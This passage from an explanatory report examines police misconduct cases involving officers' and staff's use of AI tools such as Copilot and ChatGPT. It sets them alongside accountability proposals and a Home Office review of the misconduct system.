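A lack of AI training could explain some of the alleged conduct better than the rest. An officer might need a course to know which version of Copilot is safe for a witness statement, but a senior detective should already know that the reasons in a decision log have to be genuine. If the IOPC found that the detective had knowingly recorded invented reasons, the force's failure to provide AI training would be a poor excuse.

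The IOPC can find a case to answer against the detective and also recommend changes to the force, so it does not have to choose between the two explanations. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition from the human rights group Liberty, similarly calls for a named person to be accountable for every AI-assisted decision, with clear consequences for misuse, and for every officer who uses AI to be trained.

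### Other disciplinary cases involving AI

There are few cases to compare with the detective's. Daily News reports that a member of police staff in Gloucestershire recently lost their job for repeatedly bypassing security restrictions to use AI chatbots for police work. The claim should be treated with caution. It appears in one sentence of the same machine-written summary that gives the Derbyshire detective's rank, and it leaves out which chatbots the person used and what information they entered.

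If the report is right, the Gloucestershire case differs from the detective's. Getting around a security block several times is good evidence that someone knew they were breaking a rule. Derbyshire had approved Copilot, so a detective there could open it without getting around anything. The conduct regulations for officers also don't apply to police staff, who work under employment contracts and their force's disciplinary policy.

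Dorset Police (2026) reported no disciplinary proceedings over AI in response to a freedom of information request about both officers and staff. The request did not ask about informal action, so the response would not have included a case like Cole's, which ended in a conversation with her supervisor.

National figures may not include a case like this for some time. The official statistics count misconduct cases in the financial year when forces finalise them, according to the *User guide to police misconduct statistics*. A case that began in August 2026 and took 16 months would first appear in the figures for 2027/28.

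The closest foreign comparison is in Seattle, where someone complained in 2024 that a police sergeant had used tools like ChatGPT to help write emails and internal reports. The city's police watchdog cleared the sergeant. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) reports that the department had no AI policy of its own and that the watchdog urged it to write one. The Derbyshire detective could point to a gap in the reported rules on decisions, but not in the rules on case information.

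### The Home Office review of police accountability

The government may change the misconduct system while the detective's case is still open. *August 2026* (StopWatch UK, 2026) describes a Home Office review, announced on 30 July and led by Dame Lynne Owens, a former head of the National Crime Agency, and the barrister Jason Beer KC. They will examine misconduct cases from start to finish, aiming to make the system "speedier, simpler and more effective" and give officers and the public more confidence in it.

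The Police Federation, which represents officers up to the rank of chief inspector, wants the review to address how these processes affect serving officers. It also campaigns for time limits on investigations. A long investigation can badly damage the life of an officer who did nothing wrong, and memories fade as it goes on. The Federation does not appear to have commented on the detective's case.

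StopWatch UK, which campaigns for police accountability, suspects the Federation wants greater leniency. It predicts the Federation would like cases cancelled if they remain unresolved after a year, and objects that the police often cause the delays. A strict one-year limit would end the average independent investigation about four months early and give forces a reason to hand over documents slowly. A better rule might let an independent lawyer close a case that had stalled without good reason.

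The review probably won't affect the detective. Its leaders have to report, ministers have to accept their proposals, and Parliament may have to change the law. If the investigation takes the average time, the IOPC could decide whether the detective has a case to answer before most of those steps are complete.

Changes to the misconduct rules can take months to come into effect. In October 2025, the home secretary accepted a recommendation that misconduct cases should use the criminal law's test for whether an officer's use of force was justified. The new test took effect eight months later, on 30 June 2026, and the IOPC does not apply it to case-to-answer decisions already made under the old one. None of the allegations against the detective involves force, but if the government handled changes from the new review in the same way, they would be most likely to affect the detective if the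 investigation ran well into 2027 or beyond.
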